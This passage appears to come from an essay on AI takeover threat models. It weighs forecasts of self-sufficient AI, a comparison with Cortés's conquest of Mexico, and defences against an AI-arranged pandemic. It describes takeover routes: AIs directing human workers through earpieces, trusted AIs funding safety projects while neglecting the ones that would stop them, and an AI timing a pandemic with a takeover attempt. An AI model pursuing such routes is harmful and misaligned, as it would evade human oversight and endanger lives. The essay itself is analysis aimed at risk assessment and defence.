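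Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she judged that such a population was more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. He gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

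Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robots. Cotra thinks today's robots are limited mainly by their intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also a problem, especially their hands, and that robots break down too often. He also suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even if they still had all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies have strong financial reasons to train AI on these jobs.

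If an AI wanted to survive and depended on people, exterminating them would be irrational, but the AI could still take over. Cotra thinks that AI systems could control the world while people still did essential physical work. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thinks it would need tens of millions of workers and hopes people would refuse. In most European colonies, the rulers similarly depended on the labour of people they controlled. The Spaniards in Mexico relied on Indigenous labour, and each epidemic left them with fewer workers.

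### Knowing what is killing you

Defenders today have germ theory and vaccines, which no one had in 1520, and can often identify a new pathogen within weeks. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes modern defences a central objection to the *AI 2027* scenario. He calls biological doom "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes, and argues that if AI can transform industry by 2030, defenders with their own AI should also be able to fill buildings with sensors and air filters by then.

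In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario. But in the scenario all the most advanced AIs are working against people, so the defenders would have to rely on their enemies to build the defences. Those AIs could fund many impressive safety projects and neglect the few that would stop them.

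Tom Davidson, another researcher in the same discussion, is more hopeful. He suggests that people could ask outside experts for their fifty best ideas and compare them with the AI's. If the AI kept missing good ones, that would be evidence against the AI. He also argues that defenders whose AI was six months behind might still cope, because a takeover would require years of physical construction. Kokotajlo thinks six months could be too far behind, and doubts that people would agree on what the AI's omissions meant.

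People can also know about a danger and fail to prepare for it. People in 1918 understood that influenza was contagious, but only one of the two Samoas kept it out. Yudkowsky complains in the same discussion that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a security organisation, warns that existing arms-control bodies, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, lack the capabilities and agility to manage the risks that AI adds.

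These doubts are reasonable, but defenders are still much better placed than they were in 1520. Modern knowledge helps most against a natural pandemic or a human attacker, and would help least against an AI that people trusted to run their defences.

### A stronger precedent or a different argument?

Some people would say that the possibility of a planned pandemic makes the comparison with Cortés more alarming. Cortés needed luck, but Kokotajlo suggested in his exchange with Barnett that an AI might arrange a pandemic at about the time it tried to take over. If so, the fact that the epidemic was not Cortés's own doing does not make AI safer.

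The other view is that this is a new argument that relies little on the example of Cortés. Barnett thought that pandemics caused by AI deserved study as a separate risk, which does not depend on any precedent of conquerors winning through strategy or technology. The history of deliberate infection is little help here, since the smallpox blankets at Fort Pitt had no proven effect.

Both views contain some truth, but the second better describes what the historical evidence can show. For a planned pandemic to give an AI control, the AI must be able to cause a severe one, it must keep running afterwards, and the survivors must fail to stop it. Suppose each of these has a 50% chance, given that the ones before it have happened. The chance of all three is then 12.5%. The conquest of Mexico is evidence only about the last, since it shows how an epidemic can weaken a society's resistance. The other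 two depend on biology, robots and supply chains. Even if someone raised the last chance from 50% to 90% because of the conquest, the total would rise only to 22.5%.
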